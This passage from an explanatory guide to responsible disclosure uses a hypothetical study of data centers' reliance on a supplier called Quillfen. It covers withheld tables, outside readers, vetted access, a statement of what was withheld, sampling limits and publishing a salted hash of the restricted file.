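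The 120 days do not apply to the list of sites or the table of spares, which have no release date. The team reviews them once a year. An operator's entries may become harmless once it has built up its stock or switched suppliers, and the team can then release them if someone has a use for them. Counts of spares go out of date quickly, so the team can also delete them after a year or two to avoid having to guard the file.

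### Outside readers and vetted access

The team asks two people to read the full draft, including the withheld tables. One has managed security for large buildings, and the other advises a government on industrial policy and is a typical reader of this kind of research. Neither has a stake in Quillfen, the operators or the think tank's funders. Even an honest reader may reach an unusual conclusion, as the 12–6 vote on one of the bird flu papers showed, so a second opinion is worthwhile.

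Each reader judges whether any passage helps an attacker more than it helps the people who need the study, and whether the evidence, including the unpublished part, supports the conclusions. A reader who wants something removed has to identify the passage and say what should replace it, which makes it harder for one nervous reader to stop the whole study. The team makes the final decision, but it publishes the number of readers and says whether it took their advice.

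In the example, both readers agree that the list of 41 sites should stay out. The policy adviser asks for a breakdown by country, because a government would want to know how exposed it is. The security manager objects that one country has only three sites in the sample, so they would be easy to identify. The team leaves that country out and gives figures for the other two.

Some researchers will ask for the withheld data, and vetting them favors insiders. IBBIS's request form for the DNA screening data probably has this effect. The Partnership on AI foresaw accusations of gatekeeping and noted that checking whether people are researchers takes resources.

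It is best to publish in a way that requires vetting as seldom as possible. The team can publish its method with invented sites so that readers can test it. Anyone can also apply the method to new sites, but they have the same duty to tell the owners what they find.

If a request does need the restricted data, someone outside the team should decide whether to grant it, based on what the requester wants to check and how they will protect the file. An affiliation can be evidence of trustworthiness, but a published record or a reference should do as well. The team should also report how many requests it refused. Some unfairness will remain, which is a reason to withhold only what is clearly dangerous.

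### Saying what is missing

Secrecy can hide poor analysis, and readers of the redacted Gladstone report could not rule that out. A statement of what the team withheld should give readers enough to judge the rest. For the Quillfen study it might read:

> We withheld the names of 41 data centers and our counts of their spare components. The counts come from interviews at 38 sites; three operators refused to be interviewed. We notified nine companies 120 days before publication, and six replied. Two readers with no stake in the companies saw everything. One official asked us to delay publication but gave no reason, and we did not delay. Every March, we will review what we withheld and publish the result.

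An attacker learns from the statement that some sites keep few spares, but this does little harm because anyone would guess it. The statement is useful to other researchers, who learn that the evidence on spares is incomplete and that a third of the operators did not respond.

The published text also has to support the main finding without the hidden tables, so the team publishes its sample size and how it chose the sites. If the 60 data centers were a random sample of large ones, 41 out of 60 would put Quillfen's true share at roughly 56 to 79 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But the sample was not random, because the team chose sites whose staff would talk to it. A critic can see that from the published text and argue that operators willing to talk might also buy the same equipment.

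The team can also publish a digital fingerprint of the withheld file, a short code calculated from its contents. Anyone who receives the file later can recalculate the code and confirm that the team has not changed the evidence. Security researchers use this method to prove that they found a flaw before they disclosed it. The Partnership on AI has raised the problem that a careful researcher can lose credit for a discovery to somebody who publishes first, and a fingerprint would help with this too. The team should add random text to the file before calculating the code, or an attacker could use the code to test guesses about what is in the file.

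A fingerprint shows only that the file is unchanged, so the file may still contain mistakes. The readers' check is the main protection against them until the team releases the data or somebody repeats the study. If neither happens, policymakers should treat any conclusion that depends on the hidden part as one team's claim and be slow to spend money based on it.
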